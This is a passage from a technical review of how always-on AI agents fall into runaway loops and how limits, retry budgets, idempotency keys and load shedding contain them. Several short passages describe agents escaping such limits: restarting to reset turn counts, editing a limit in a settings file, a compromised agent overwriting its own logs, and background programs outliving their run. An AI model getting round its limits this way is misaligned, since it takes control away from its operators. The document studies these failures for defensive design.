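In all these experiments, sessions arrived from outside, and no agent created a task for itself. A slow session made the same calls as a fast one, only later. In the wake model's terms, the gain was zero, and the failure sustained itself because each call took more work to serve. The results are therefore not evidence that an agent's own wakes can keep a failure going. Lu and colleagues also left out sessions that start other sessions, where a parent may keep its context open while its child waits for the server.

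A collapsed server affects a single agent's capacity more directly, by making runs take longer. Longer runs use up spare capacity, just as context growth does in the wake model. For the agent, the server's failure would be a trigger, and any reminders or checks the agent created because of the delay could become a second sustaining effect.

Those follow-ups might also return to the same server as new sessions, raising λ when the server is least able to handle the load. Nobody has tested this combined loop. The clients in *Inside the Trap* never retried or abandoned a call.

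An agent normally places little demand on the cache between wakes. Anthropic's cached prefixes expire after five minutes or an hour without use, depending on the setting. With the five-minute setting, they expire before the next half-hourly check, so competition for cache space occurs mainly within runs. OpenClaw's *Prompt caching* describes how a check every 55 minutes can keep a one-hour cache alive if it runs in the same conversation, though not if it starts a fresh session each time.

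Some programs go further and resend the prompt on a timer to keep the cache from expiring. Khailo (2026), in *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays*, tested this during ten-minute pauses with Anthropic's cache, which expires after five minutes. The prefix was gone in all 48 tests without resending and still there in all 40 with it. The cheapest safe interval was about four minutes, or 15 calls an hour for an idle agent. Khailo argues that if everyone did this, every prefix would look recently used, and the server could no longer use recency to choose which ones to evict. These self-generated calls would then compete for the cache whose loss sustains the collapse. Khailo measured only one client's traffic, however, so the effect on a shared server remains a prediction.

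## Limits on turns, spending and chains of causes

The simplest damping mechanism is a fixed limit that software enforces. It works the same way on an endless loop and a metastable failure, so an operator doesn't have to diagnose the problem first. How much protection it gives depends on what the software counts and when the count resets.

| Limit | What the software counts | Where the count lives | What happens at the limit | Which loop escapes |
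|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | Model calls in one run | The program that runs the agent | The run stops, often with an error | Runs that start more runs |
| Timeout | Time since the run began | The scheduler | The run stops | Many short runs, or programs left running in the background |
| Budget per run | Tokens or money in one run | The program, or a gateway in front of the model | The software refuses the next model call | Many cheap runs |
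| Budget per day | Tokens or money across all runs | The gateway or the provider's account | The software refuses every call until the next day | A loop that resumes the next day, or one that uses only free tools |
| Minimum interval | Time since the last wake | The scheduler | The wake waits, merges with another or disappears | Wakes that arrive by another path |
| Cap on pending tasks | Self-created tasks not yet done | The task store | The software refuses new tasks | A task that creates its successor as it finishes |
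| Expiry date | A job's age or number of runs | The scheduler | The job ends | A job that creates a replacement first |

### Why a limit on each run is not enough

*When Agents Do Not Stop* notes that the main frameworks for building agents offer turn caps, though developers sometimes omit them or put them where they don't cover the loop. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run that exceeds its maximum number of turns ends with an error. What happens next depends on the developer's program, and if it restarts the run, the cap has only interrupted the loop.

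An agent that wakes itself every five minutes runs 288 times a day. If each run is capped at 20 turns, the agent can still make 20 × 288 = 5,760 model calls a day without breaking the cap. A cap on each run doesn't limit the total unless something also limits the number of runs. The repeated welcome messages of May 2026 continued in this way despite a limit on each session.

An agent may also be able to reset its turn count. *Quine* (2026) describes agents that can restart themselves with the same task and an empty context window, which lets them continue after the window fills up. If the restart also cleared the turn count, the agent would get another 20 turns each time.

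A timeout can catch a single tool call that hangs for hours, which a turn cap misses. *AgentSpawn* (2026), a design for coding agents that create helper agents, proposes a 30-minute limit for each helper. But stopping a run does not necessarily stop what it started. Ash's two background programs would have outlasted any timeout on the run that launched them, unless the software had also killed the programs left over from that run.

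A daily budget covers all runs, so it does limit total spending, at least approximately. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that an earlier system, Agent Contracts, checks spending only between actions, so one call can exceed the budget. If an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget and its next call costs 60 cents, it will have spent $5.50. Software can prevent this by reserving the maximum cost of each call beforehand and releasing the unspent part afterwards. However, it will then refuse some calls that would have fitted within the budget, such as one that could cost 60 cents but usually costs five.

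Once the daily budget runs out, the agent can't answer its owner. If a loop uses up the budget by nine in the morning, the owner loses the money and can't use the agent for the rest of the day. A separate, smaller budget for self-generated work would leave the remainder for external work.

### Token buckets

Minimum intervals limit how often an agent wakes, but they handle bursts badly. If ten background commands finish together, a five-minute interval spreads their results over 45 minutes unless the software merges them. A token bucket allows the burst and still limits the long-term rate. The tokens here are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens that models read. The bucket has a capacity b and a refill rate r:

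1. The bucket starts with b permits.
2. It gains r permits an hour until it is full.
3. Each wake uses one permit. If none is left, the software delays, merges or drops the wake.

In t hours, the agent can wake at most b + rt times. If the capacity b is 10 and the refill rate r is 12 an hour, a loop that tries to wake the agent every five seconds succeeds ten times in the first 45 seconds and then once every five minutes. Over a day, it wakes the agent at most 10 + 12 × 24 = 298 times instead of 17,280. A plain limit of 12 wakes per clock hour would give a similar daily total, but it would allow 24 wakes within a few minutes, 12 just before the hour and 12 just after.

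The same bucket could end the metastable failure in the wake model, in which a burst of 12 wakes raised the example agent's gain from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose the bucket applies only to self-generated wakes, and the software drops any that arrive when it is empty. After the burst, the agent's 20 runs an hour cause 16 more wakes an hour. Saved permits let all of them through for two and a half hours, while the backlog grows from 12 to 17. After that, only 12 self-generated wakes an hour get through. With the 6 external wakes, the agent receives 18 an hour and can complete 20, so the backlog shrinks by 2 an hour. Three and a half hours later, the backlog is back to the threshold of ten and the gain returns to 0.4. By then the software has dropped 14 wakes.

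With such a bucket, the backlog in this model eventually shrinks at any gain, as long as the rate of external wakes plus the refill rate is below the agent's capacity. A single bucket for all wakes would protect the owner less, because self-generated wakes could use up the permits that the owner's messages need.

### Task caps and expiry dates

A cap on pending tasks limits the backlog but not the total work. Claude Code, for example, has a cap of 50. If each of 50 one-off tasks runs after half an hour and schedules another like it, the agent completes 100 runs an hour, or 2,400 a day, without ever having more than 50 tasks pending.

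Expiry dates, such as Claude Code's seven-day limit, stop jobs that their owners have forgotten. Users of Snowflake's coding agent can set an end date or a maximum number of runs, but by default a task never ends, according to the company's *Scheduled tasks*. Closing the program does not reliably end a task, because Claude Code restores unexpired tasks when the user resumes a session, according to Anthropic. If a job can create a copy of itself, the copy must inherit the original's expiry date, or a copy made on the sixth day could run for another seven days.

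### Depth limits and shared budgets

A lineage record lets each wake inherit limits from the run that led to it. When an external event wakes the agent, the scheduler creates a record with a depth of zero and a budget. If the agent requests another wake during that run, the scheduler copies the record, adds one to the depth and attaches the copy to the new wake. The scheduler counts the depth without involving the model and refuses any wake that would exceed the maximum.

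A depth limit guarantees that every chain ends, but chains can branch. If each run causes three wakes and the maximum depth is 4, one email can lead to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further runs. At 20 turns each, the 121 runs, including the first, make 2,420 model calls without exceeding the turn cap or the depth limit. Raising the maximum depth to 5 would allow 363 further runs.

A shared budget fixes this. Suppose the email comes with a budget of 40 runs. The first run uses one and gives 13 to each of its three children. Each child uses one and gives 4 to each of its own three children, which each use one and give 1 to each of theirs. The budget is then used up after 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 runs, so the fourth generation of 81 runs never starts.

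*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a tree of agents stays within the first agent's budget if each agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its children stays within its own budget. Retries draw on the same budget. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, treats the budget as fuel that a parent lends to its children. The software blocks any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel, and a child's loan returns to the parent when the child retires.

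Giving each agent its own spending ceiling limits total spending less effectively than having agents draw on a shared balance. If a parent agent with a $10 ceiling creates three children, each with its own $10 ceiling, no child has more authority than its parent, but the three children together can spend $30. Zhu and Wang identify this gap in AIP, a protocol that passes a spending ceiling from agent to agent and relies on other software to track the running total.

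Even a correct division of the budget can fail when a reply goes missing. In Zhu and Wang's example, two workers may each make one payment. Worker B pays. Worker A sends its payment, but the confirmation never arrives, so the controller assumes that A has died and returns its share to the parent. B receives that share and pays again. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments from a budget for two. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or failed, since a timeout proves neither, though some of the budget may then stay locked permanently. This matters for runaway agents because a controller would return the most money by mistake during an outage, when many requests time out at once.

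Several designs set the maximum depth at three. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, can nest three layers deep by default, and at the limit the software withholds the tool for starting more. *Springdrift* (2026), a program for running persistent agents, has the same default. *AgentSpawn* also proposes three but describes adaptive limits as an open problem. Claude Code also allows 20 subagents at a time by default, but new ones can start as others finish, and the handbook lists cases in which the count can exceed 20. These limits apply to helpers within a task, whereas a depth limit for wakes would need to persist after the task ends.

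*LCM* (2026) requires an agent that delegates to keep part of the task and hand over something smaller, instead of setting a fixed depth limit. The chain must therefore eventually reach a piece that an agent does itself. The evaluation found no runaway delegation. The rule suits tasks that divide into parts, but it suits always-on agents less well because a recurring task such as "check again in an hour" never gets smaller. The rule would therefore forbid ordinary monitoring along with the loops. It also exempts work that an agent splits among parallel helpers, so it does not limit how many can run at once.

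### Precedents from e-mail and cloud services

E-mail programs have had to deal with self-generated messages for decades. If two people on holiday both have automatic replies turned on, each reply can trigger another. The standard *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) recommends that an automatic reply carry a header, Auto-Submitted, which marks it as automatic, and that other programs not reply to messages marked this way. An out-of-office program should also, by default, send the same person at most one notice every seven days. This limits the number of replies when the first rule fails, for instance because the other program leaves out the header.

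Mail servers also count hops. Each server that relays a message adds a "Received" line, and the mail-transfer standard that Klensin edited in 2008 recommends rejecting a message only after it has accumulated a large number of these lines, normally at least 100. The standard describes counting these lines as effective but rarely optimal. Failure notices carry an empty return address, and a server must not send a failure notice to an empty address, which stops the notices from multiplying.

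Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, regarded hop counting as a last resort and gave a more extreme example than the 120 descendants. A user has three accounts and forwards each one to the other two. Every message becomes two at each hop, so with a limit of 50 hops the sender receives 2⁵⁰ failure notices, about 1.1 quadrillion. In Bernstein's mail software, each forwarder instead added its address in a "Delivered-To" line and refused any message that already listed that address. If at least two of the three hosts do this, the sender receives only a few failure notices.

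An agent's lineage could likewise list the jobs in the chain, and the scheduler could refuse a job that is already listed. This would work for jobs with fixed identifiers, but poorly for tasks that a model writes, because the model can word the same task differently each time.

AWS has a depth limit for Lambda, a service that runs a customer's function whenever an event occurs. A function might read a message from a queue and mistakenly write its result to the same queue, which starts the function again. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that supported services attach a count to each event and that Lambda stops the chain after about 16 runs. Events from other sources can still start the function. The check is on by default, and AWS extended it to all its commercial regions in August 2026 (AWS, 2026).

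The count travels with the event, so it is lost when the event passes through a service that doesn't pass it on. Lambda cannot detect a loop that includes DynamoDB, an AWS database, and AWS also advises customers to set billing alarms. The AWS email about a stopped loop can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, although a usage metric records the stop immediately. Branching is also a problem if each event carries only its own depth, because a function that wrote two messages per run could run 65,535 times before all its branches reached a depth of 16.

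GitHub is stricter with its workflows, which are scripts that run when something happens in a code repository. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that each workflow can use a built-in credential, and that most events caused with that credential don't start another workflow. This amounts to a depth limit of zero. Events that explicitly request a run are exceptions. When a workflow opens or updates a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the resulting runs wait for a person's approval.

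Developers can get around GitHub's rule by giving the workflow a personal access token, which makes its actions look like a person's. Personal agents often have the same problem from the start, because they comment on code or send email from their owner's account. The account name alone is then not enough for a filter to separate the agent's actions from the owner's.

### Where lineage gets lost

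The simplest way to lose lineage is through a memory file. One run writes "look into the failed backup" in a checklist, a timer wakes the agent half an hour later, and the new run reads the line. Because a timer started the new run, the scheduler gives it a depth of zero and a full budget, even though the work came from the earlier run. The scheduler could store each entry's lineage where the model can't edit it, and give a run the highest depth among the entries it reads. But a long-lived agent reads many old notes, so depths would rise until the scheduler refused ordinary work because of something the agent wrote weeks earlier.

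Lambda has a small version of this problem when it hands several messages to a function at once. AWS uses the highest count among them and drops the whole batch if that count exceeds 16, so a new message can be lost along with an old one. Budgets have another problem when a run has more than one cause. Zhu and Wang point out that if two branches refer to the same share of the original budget, adding them together counts that share twice.

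A chat message usually carries only text, so it loses its lineage. An email reply can name the message it answers, which would let the scheduler look up that message's lineage. Moore's recommendations for email exclude instant messaging, however. A gateway, which passes messages between two systems, can also discard the information that prevents loops. According to Klensin's standard, gateways that forwarded mail using only its visible "To" and "Cc" lines repeatedly caused loops.

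Another owner's agent may drop the record, reset it or forge it. Cisco says that removing the "Received" header is a common cause of runaway mail loops. Similarly, Kaplan and Pascual (2014) write in *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* that loops in internet telephony would not continue indefinitely if intermediary servers at least copied the hop count from the incoming call and reduced it by one. Bernstein thought that mail loops could never be fully prevented, because other hosts can defeat any method of stopping them.

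An owner can still limit activity on their own side with a small token bucket for each correspondent. Like the seven-day rule for out-of-office replies, this needs no cooperation from the other side. For wakes with no record of what caused them, a small shared budget is the safer default. If each one got a fresh budget, a loop would get a new allowance each time its record was lost.

### Useful work and editable limits

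A fixed limit can stop a legitimate long job as well as a runaway. A cap of 20 turns would have cut off at least a tenth of the requests in the *TraceLab* recordings. Some AWS Lambda customers use loops deliberately, and in the forum thread *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, Lambda's check for recursive loops appears to have stopped one such loop after its 16th round. Customers at first had to contact support to switch the check off for their whole account, but AWS later let them switch it off for a single function.

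Cutting off a task can also create more work. If a task needs 30 turns and each run stops at 20 without saving its progress, the next run starts from the beginning and stops in the same place. The task never finishes, and every attempt uses another 20 turns. A limit does less harm if the software saves the work and asks a person whether to continue, although answering these requests can take up much of that person's time when there are many long tasks.

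A limit enforced by code is still weak if the agent can change it, for example by editing a number in a settings file. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, which examined OpenClaw's code in March 2026, found that a compromised agent could overwrite or delete its own logs. A lineage record kept in those logs would be equally vulnerable.

A limit can also have a less obvious gap than a writable file. In Claude's desktop app, the form for custom schedules rejects anything more frequent than once an hour, but a user can also ask Claude to set the schedule, and Anthropic states that Claude isn't held to the hourly limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this by fixing ceilings on depth and computing cost when a session starts. Software outside the agent tracks the ceilings, which can only fall as one agent delegates to another. In Zhu and Wang's design, the model can propose work,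 but it cannot create budget, refund it or declare a payment settled.

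## Retries and how to contain them

During an outage, most of an agent's activity can be retries. Several layers of software can each add their own retries, and a limit on turns or spending applies to retries and useful work alike.

### Four places where an agent retries

The client library, the code that sends requests to a service, usually retries first. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists three attempts as the default for AWS libraries. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Python library also makes up to three attempts at a model call. The framework that runs the agent may wrap each call in another retry loop. If those retries also fail, the model reads the error and may call the tool again. If the run ends with the task undone, the agent may find the task still on its checklist at the next scheduled wake and start over.

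Suppose a service is down for two hours, the first three layers make three attempts each, and the agent wakes every half hour:

| Layer | What it does after a failure | Requests to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Client library | Sends the request twice more | 3 |
| Framework | Calls the library twice more | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Model | Calls the tool twice more | 3 × 9 = 27 |
| Scheduled wakes | Four wakes find the task undone | 4 × 27 = 108 |

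If only one of the first three layers retried, the total would be 12. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with three tries each, which multiply the load on a failing database by 243. For most operations that use few resources, it recommends retrying at a single layer.

The multiplication is easy to miss in testing because it is large only when nearly every attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, a limit of 27 attempts leads to an average of (1 − p²⁷)/(1 − p) attempts. This average is 2 when half of attempts fail, 9.4 when 90% fail, and 27 in a complete outage.

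In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) simulated a chain of five services, each with twice the capacity it normally needed. When 60% of requests failed at three of the services, adding three retries at each layer reduced the share of users' requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%, because the retries took queue space from new requests. Peak load rose only 1.34-fold, rather than the predicted 10.3-fold, because the services dropped requests once their queues were full. The multiplication formula therefore gives an upper bound on load, but even a small increase can do harm.

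Small models may repeat a failed call because they have just seen it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six small models a choice of four possible calls. The probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the call and its error message entered the transcript. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt made exact repeats more common, because the model then faced the same context that had produced the mistake. An agent that wakes in a fresh session could have the same problem if nothing records the earlier failure. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models in commercial agents.

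### Backoff and jitter

With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failed attempt, usually doubling the wait until it reaches a cap. AWS's libraries use the formula

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base × 2ʳ),

where r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds after a temporary error and one second after the service has refused a request for exceeding a rate limit. The random factor is jitter. Without it, a thousand clients that failed at the same moment would all retry at the same moment. Mehan and Saluja found jitter in only one of 113 retry settings in open-source Python projects, and 31% of the settings had no delay at all.

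Neither technique limits the number of retries. AWS's default is three attempts, and after temporary errors the two waits between them average 75 milliseconds in total. Retrying this quickly can get a request past a brief network fault, but in a two-hour outage all three attempts fail in quick succession.

Brooker (2022) explains in *What is Backoff For?* that longer waits between retries reduce the total work only if they also delay the client's next job. Backing off slows a small group of workers that each finish one request before starting another, but it doesn't slow a million independent website visitors, because new visitors keep arriving while the earlier ones wait. The postponed retries also form a hidden queue, which can delay recovery once the service returns.

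An always-on agent can resemble either case. If it waits inside a run, it makes fewer requests, but it also completes fewer runs an hour while email and timers add to its backlog. If it ends the run and sets a reminder, it can do other work, but the reminder raises its gain. An agent that starts many background commands or subagents behaves more like the website, because each can send requests while the others wait.

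### Retry budgets

A retry budget caps retries as a share of first attempts. With a 10% budget, 100 first attempts allow at most 10 retries, however many requests fail. In the database example from Bronson and colleagues, the database could handle 300 queries a second, so one retry per query limited the safe load to 150. A 10% budget would raise that limit to 300/1.1, or about 273. The database received 280, so it would still be slightly vulnerable.

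Budgets also reduce the multiplication across layers, but they don't remove it, because each layer counts a retry from the layer above as a first attempt. Three layers with separate 10% budgets can therefore increase the load by a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33, instead of 27.

Instead of a fixed percentage, AWS's libraries use a token bucket that holds 500 tokens. Each retry after a temporary error takes 14 tokens, so if every request fails, the client stops after about 35 retries. Each request that succeeds the first time adds one token, and a successful retry returns the tokens it took. In an experiment, *RetryGuard* (2025) switched off all retries at a service after the rejection rate had stayed above 20% for 30 seconds, then restored them gradually, much like a circuit breaker that acts only on retries.

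Agents can bypass these budgets unintentionally. AWS's bucket typically belongs to one client in one process, so an agent that starts a new process for each run gets a full bucket every time. A run with five failing calls and two retries for each would use only 140 of the bucket's 500 permits. When the model calls a tool again, the library counts that call as a first attempt. A budget for the whole agent would also have to count the model's repeated calls and later wakes, for instance by attaching the count to the task's lineage.

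Refusing a retry can also make the next layer try sooner. AWS's library makes an exception for programs that constantly check a queue for new work. Even when their retry budget is empty, it waits before returning the error, because otherwise the program would immediately check again. A model could also retry immediately after an instant error, so an agent's tools may need a similar delay.

### The vLLM experiments

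Lu and colleagues had shown that a model server can collapse without any retries. In November 2026, Zhang and Wang studied how retries affect such a server and which controls restore service. They ran 137 tests of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, on a single H100 graphics processor, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The workload used synthetic prompts of about 12,000 random tokens, the first 2,000 of which were the same in every prompt, and the median reply had 300 tokens. Calls arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity for two minutes, then at 2.7 times for 107 seconds, then at 0.6 times again for 720 seconds. The client gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, each after a random wait of 0.25 to 3 seconds. A call counted as delivered if the full answer arrived within 840 seconds of the call's planned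 start.

The surge left a backlog of about 182 seconds of work, so new calls could not finish within their 120-second deadline. Without retries, the spare 40% of capacity would have cleared the backlog in about 455 seconds. Retries turned each call into four attempts, which raised the load from 60% to 240% of capacity and sustained the overload that the surge had triggered.

Results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

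| Retries | Control | Delivered calls from the 720 seconds after the surge | Service recovered in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | 72–75% | Yes |
| Off | Cancellation | 89–91% | Yes |
| On | None | None | No |
| On | Cancellation | 13–15% | No |
| On | 10% retry budget | 82–85%, leaving out the first two minutes | Yes |
| On | Coalescing | All, some of them late | Yes |
| On | Coalescing, with cancellation after 10 seconds | All, some of them late | Yes |

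With retries on and no control, the server still completed requests at 95% to 98% of its capacity, but the clients had already abandoned them. Adding cancellation did not lead to recovery in any run of the three models with retries on, even though it should prevent this waste by stopping the server's work on an attempt as soon as the client disconnects. Clients in those runs received results for only 12% to 38% of the calls made after the surge. Cancellation did help when retries were off.

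Detailed traces of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggest why. The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its deadline. The server began processing the prompt, the client timed out, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Between 79% and 85% of the prompt computation went to attempts that the server later aborted. Some of this work was already running on the graphics processor and could not be stopped.

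In a separate set of tests without cancellation, recovery depended on the size of the surge. All three models recovered from a surge of 1.5 times capacity despite retries, and none recovered from 2.7 times. Two of the three recovered from a surge of twice capacity. That surge left about 107 seconds of work, close to the 120-second deadline. Each combination ran only once, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

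### Refusing a retry or joining it to running work

The 10% retry budget restored service on all three models by refusing most retries, but it did little to help calls that arrived during the surge. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it delivered answers to 51% to 54% of those calls, about the same as with no control. If an agent cannot continue without the answer, its framework, its model or a later wake may repeat the failed call.

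Coalescing attaches a repeated request to work already running. In the experiments, a proxy (a program between the client and the server) checked whether the server was still working on an earlier attempt at the same call. If so, the proxy connected the retry to that attempt, so the retry added no new work. With coalescing, every call from the surge onward received a response for all three models, though a third to half of the surge calls took more than 120 seconds.

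Immediate cancellation prevents coalescing because it removes the work that a retry could join. When Zhang and Wang combined the two, the proxy could not attach any retries, and service did not recover. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved the problem because clients always retried within 3 seconds. However, no client left permanently, so these runs did not test whether delayed cancellation would clean up abandoned work.

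A retry budget can still be better when a late answer is useless. Among calls that arrived at least two minutes after the surge, a budget with cancellation on answered more than 99% within 120 seconds, compared with about 89% for coalescing with delayed cancellation. Coalescing also limits only duplicate calls, so it doesn't help when too many different calls arrive.

Most conditions had only two to four runs per model, and all runs used one version of vLLM and one retry policy. The client sent new calls without waiting for earlier ones to return, while an agent usually waits for one answer before making its next call. Timeouts also vary, and a client that waited 600 seconds would need a backlog of about ten minutes before the same loop could start. The experiments are strong evidence that retries can sustain an overload on such a server, but no agent woke itself in them or in the tests by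 Lu and colleagues.

### When the model rewords the request

Coalescing worked because every retry was an exact copy with the same identifier. When a model retries, it writes a new request and may change the wording, the order of steps or the tool, so software that looks for identical requests can miss the repeat. Repeating a model call mostly wastes computing time, but repeating a tool call can send a second message or charge a customer twice.

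Agents often repeat actions after an error in their own code. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. They found 1,897 cases in which a block of code failed after at least one of its calls had changed something, such as adding a product to a cart. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made the calls again. From a sample, they estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries after a confirmed change left lasting harm (95% interval: 16% to 34%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. Few of the runs used models from 2026, so newer agents may do better.

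Comparing the content of calls would have been only a partial defence. It would have recognised every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strict the comparison was. Exact matching missed an agent that repeatedly saved the same address under new names. Matching would also have flagged necessary actions in 30 of the runs, such as putting a product back in the cart after the agent had emptied it.

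### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The service carries out the first request with a given key and stores the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action. The wording of a message can change between attempts, as long as the key stays the same and the service ignores the difference. Some payment services reject a repeated key if the details have changed, which still prevents a second charge.

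An agent that checks whether its first attempt worked before retrying can still duplicate the action. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 tests with nine models on simulated services, including email and billing. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the stronger models nearly always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. But when the first request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and the stronger models retried and duplicated the action in 56% of cases. Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent this without a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress.

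When every non-repeatable action accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry. Without keys on every action, hidden retries in the client library reduced the share of tasks that agents completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%.

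How well a key works therefore depends largely on who chooses it. In a pilot by Trofimov and Novikov with 17 cases and one small model, the model kept giving the same operation a new key, and the keys did not measurably reduce harm. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found that a misleading label can also keep a model from reusing the correct key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled an unrelated key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

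Software can compute the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives it from the agent, the action, the content and the time period, so a reworded email would get a new key, and an identical email sent at the next wake could too. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses only selected fields and recognises repeats for 24 hours by default. If the message text were left out, rewording would not change the key, but the service might then treat two different messages to the same person as one.

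Li recommends that the agent's software keep one key for each intended action. For an always-on agent, the software could create the key with the task and store both where the model cannot change them, so that the agent reuses the same key each time it wakes. This still fails if the model files the unfinished job as a new task, because the new task would get a new key.

Idempotency keys limit the effects of repeated requests but not their number, so an agent can still overload a service with retries that are individually harmless. The keys also don't show whether an action took effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software just after an action had taken effect. The service created no duplicates, but when the software didn't check the service's records afterwards, the outcome remained uncertain in all 100 known cases. An agent that files a follow-up task for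 each uncertain outcome would create more work for itself after such a crash.

Many services don't accept idempotency keys. When the stronger models in Li's study could neither use a key nor check the result, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could check, they duplicated comparable actions in 28% to 31% of cases, because they relied on checks that missed requests still in progress. Asking a person is safer, but it uses human attention, which may already limit the agent's capacity.

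## Dropping and suspending work under overload

A retry budget limits only retries, so it can't help when new work alone exceeds capacity. Load shedding can help then because it can drop any kind of work, though it normally acts on work that hasn't started. If work already in the system keeps a failure going, operators may also have to suspend some of it.

### Refusing work early

Admission control checks whether a system has room for a request before accepting it. Yanacek writes in *Using load shedding to avoid overload* that Amazon does this so that an overloaded server can still answer the requests it accepts before their clients stop waiting. In a load test, a well-protected server's goodput levels off near full capacity and stays there as load keeps growing, while an unprotected server's goodput can fall to zero.

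Amazon limits the length of a queue and the time a request may spend in it. Clients can specify a timeout, which the server checks when it takes a request off the queue. In the database example from Bronson and colleagues, the application waited only one second for each answer. A database that discarded queries older than that could skip most of the 2,800 waiting queries almost instantly.

Amazon's engineers also look for ways to serve the newest request first where the protocol allows it. In the same example, new queries would then finish within their one-second limit, the application would stop retrying, and the overload would end within seconds. This order works less well for an agent, because messages in a conversation depend on each other. If a user writes "book the flight" and then "make it the later one", the agent needs to read both in order. Newest-first makes more sense for independent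 jobs, such as alerts from different machines.

Yanacek also recommends finishing started work before accepting new work. If clients start a job with one call and end it with another, the server should favour the calls that end jobs. An agent that has charged a customer but not yet placed the order should likewise finish that task before it starts another.

Refusing work also uses capacity. Mendiratta and Fedorka's *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix* gives the example of a cluster that could serve 130 requests a second while refusing another 120. Beyond that total of 250, the refusals began to take capacity from successful requests. An agent can refuse work with little compute only if ordinary code does the refusing. If the model has to read each task to decide whether to drop it, every refusal requires a model call.

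### Throttling at the client

Google's *Handling Overload* describes a way to avoid some of that cost, called adaptive throttling. Each client keeps two counts for the last two minutes: the requests that its application tried to make, and the ones that the server accepted. It then refuses new requests itself, before they reach the network, with probability

max(0, (requests − K × accepts)/(requests + 1)).

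Suppose the application tries to make 100 requests every two minutes and the server accepts 40. With K = 2, the client drops each new request with probability (100 − 80)/101, or about 0.20. It therefore sends about 80 requests, of which the server accepts 40 and refuses 40. With K = 1.1, the probability rises to 0.55, so the client sends about 45 requests and the server refuses only about five. Google generally prefers K = 2 despite the waste, because the extra requests let clients detect sooner that a server has recovered.

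In a complete outage, the client would refuse 100 out of every 101 requests. The 1 in the denominator keeps the probability of refusal below 1, so the client still sends an occasional request to test the server.

Google warns that the method may not work well for clients that send requests only now and then, as many agents do. An agent that wakes every half hour starts with empty counts, so its first call always goes out. If that call fails, the chance of refusing the second is 1/2, and if the second fails too, the chance for the third is 2/3. A thousand such agents would still send at least a thousand calls every half hour to a dead service. A shared proxy could pool their counts. The open-source proxy Envoy already has a version of the formula, and its *Admission Control* explains that users can set the success rate at which refusals begin.

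### Shedding by priority

Refusing requests at random treats a person's request and a background job alike. Google instead gives each request one of four priority classes, two for work whose failure users would notice and two for work that can wait or fail. When a customer exceeds its quota, a server refuses requests in one class only if it is already refusing all requests in lower classes. Further requests made while handling a request inherit its class by default.

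At Netflix, about half of playback requests came from devices that were fetching data in case the user pressed play. After one outage, Android devices sent a large backlog of these requests, which they had saved to retry. The servers dropped them and kept accepting requests from people who had pressed play. Mendiratta and Fedorka think the spike could otherwise have delayed recovery. An agent that saves failed tasks for later could produce a similar spike when a service returns.

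*How Uber Conquered Database Overload* (Vaidya, Deshpande and Ma, 2026) describes how Uber's databases first handled overload without priorities. They dropped requests that had waited too long and, under pressure, switched to serving the newest requests first. This kept the databases running, but it dropped user-facing requests as readily as background jobs. Because the waiting limit was fixed, requests also failed at the same time, and the clients' simultaneous retries caused another overload.

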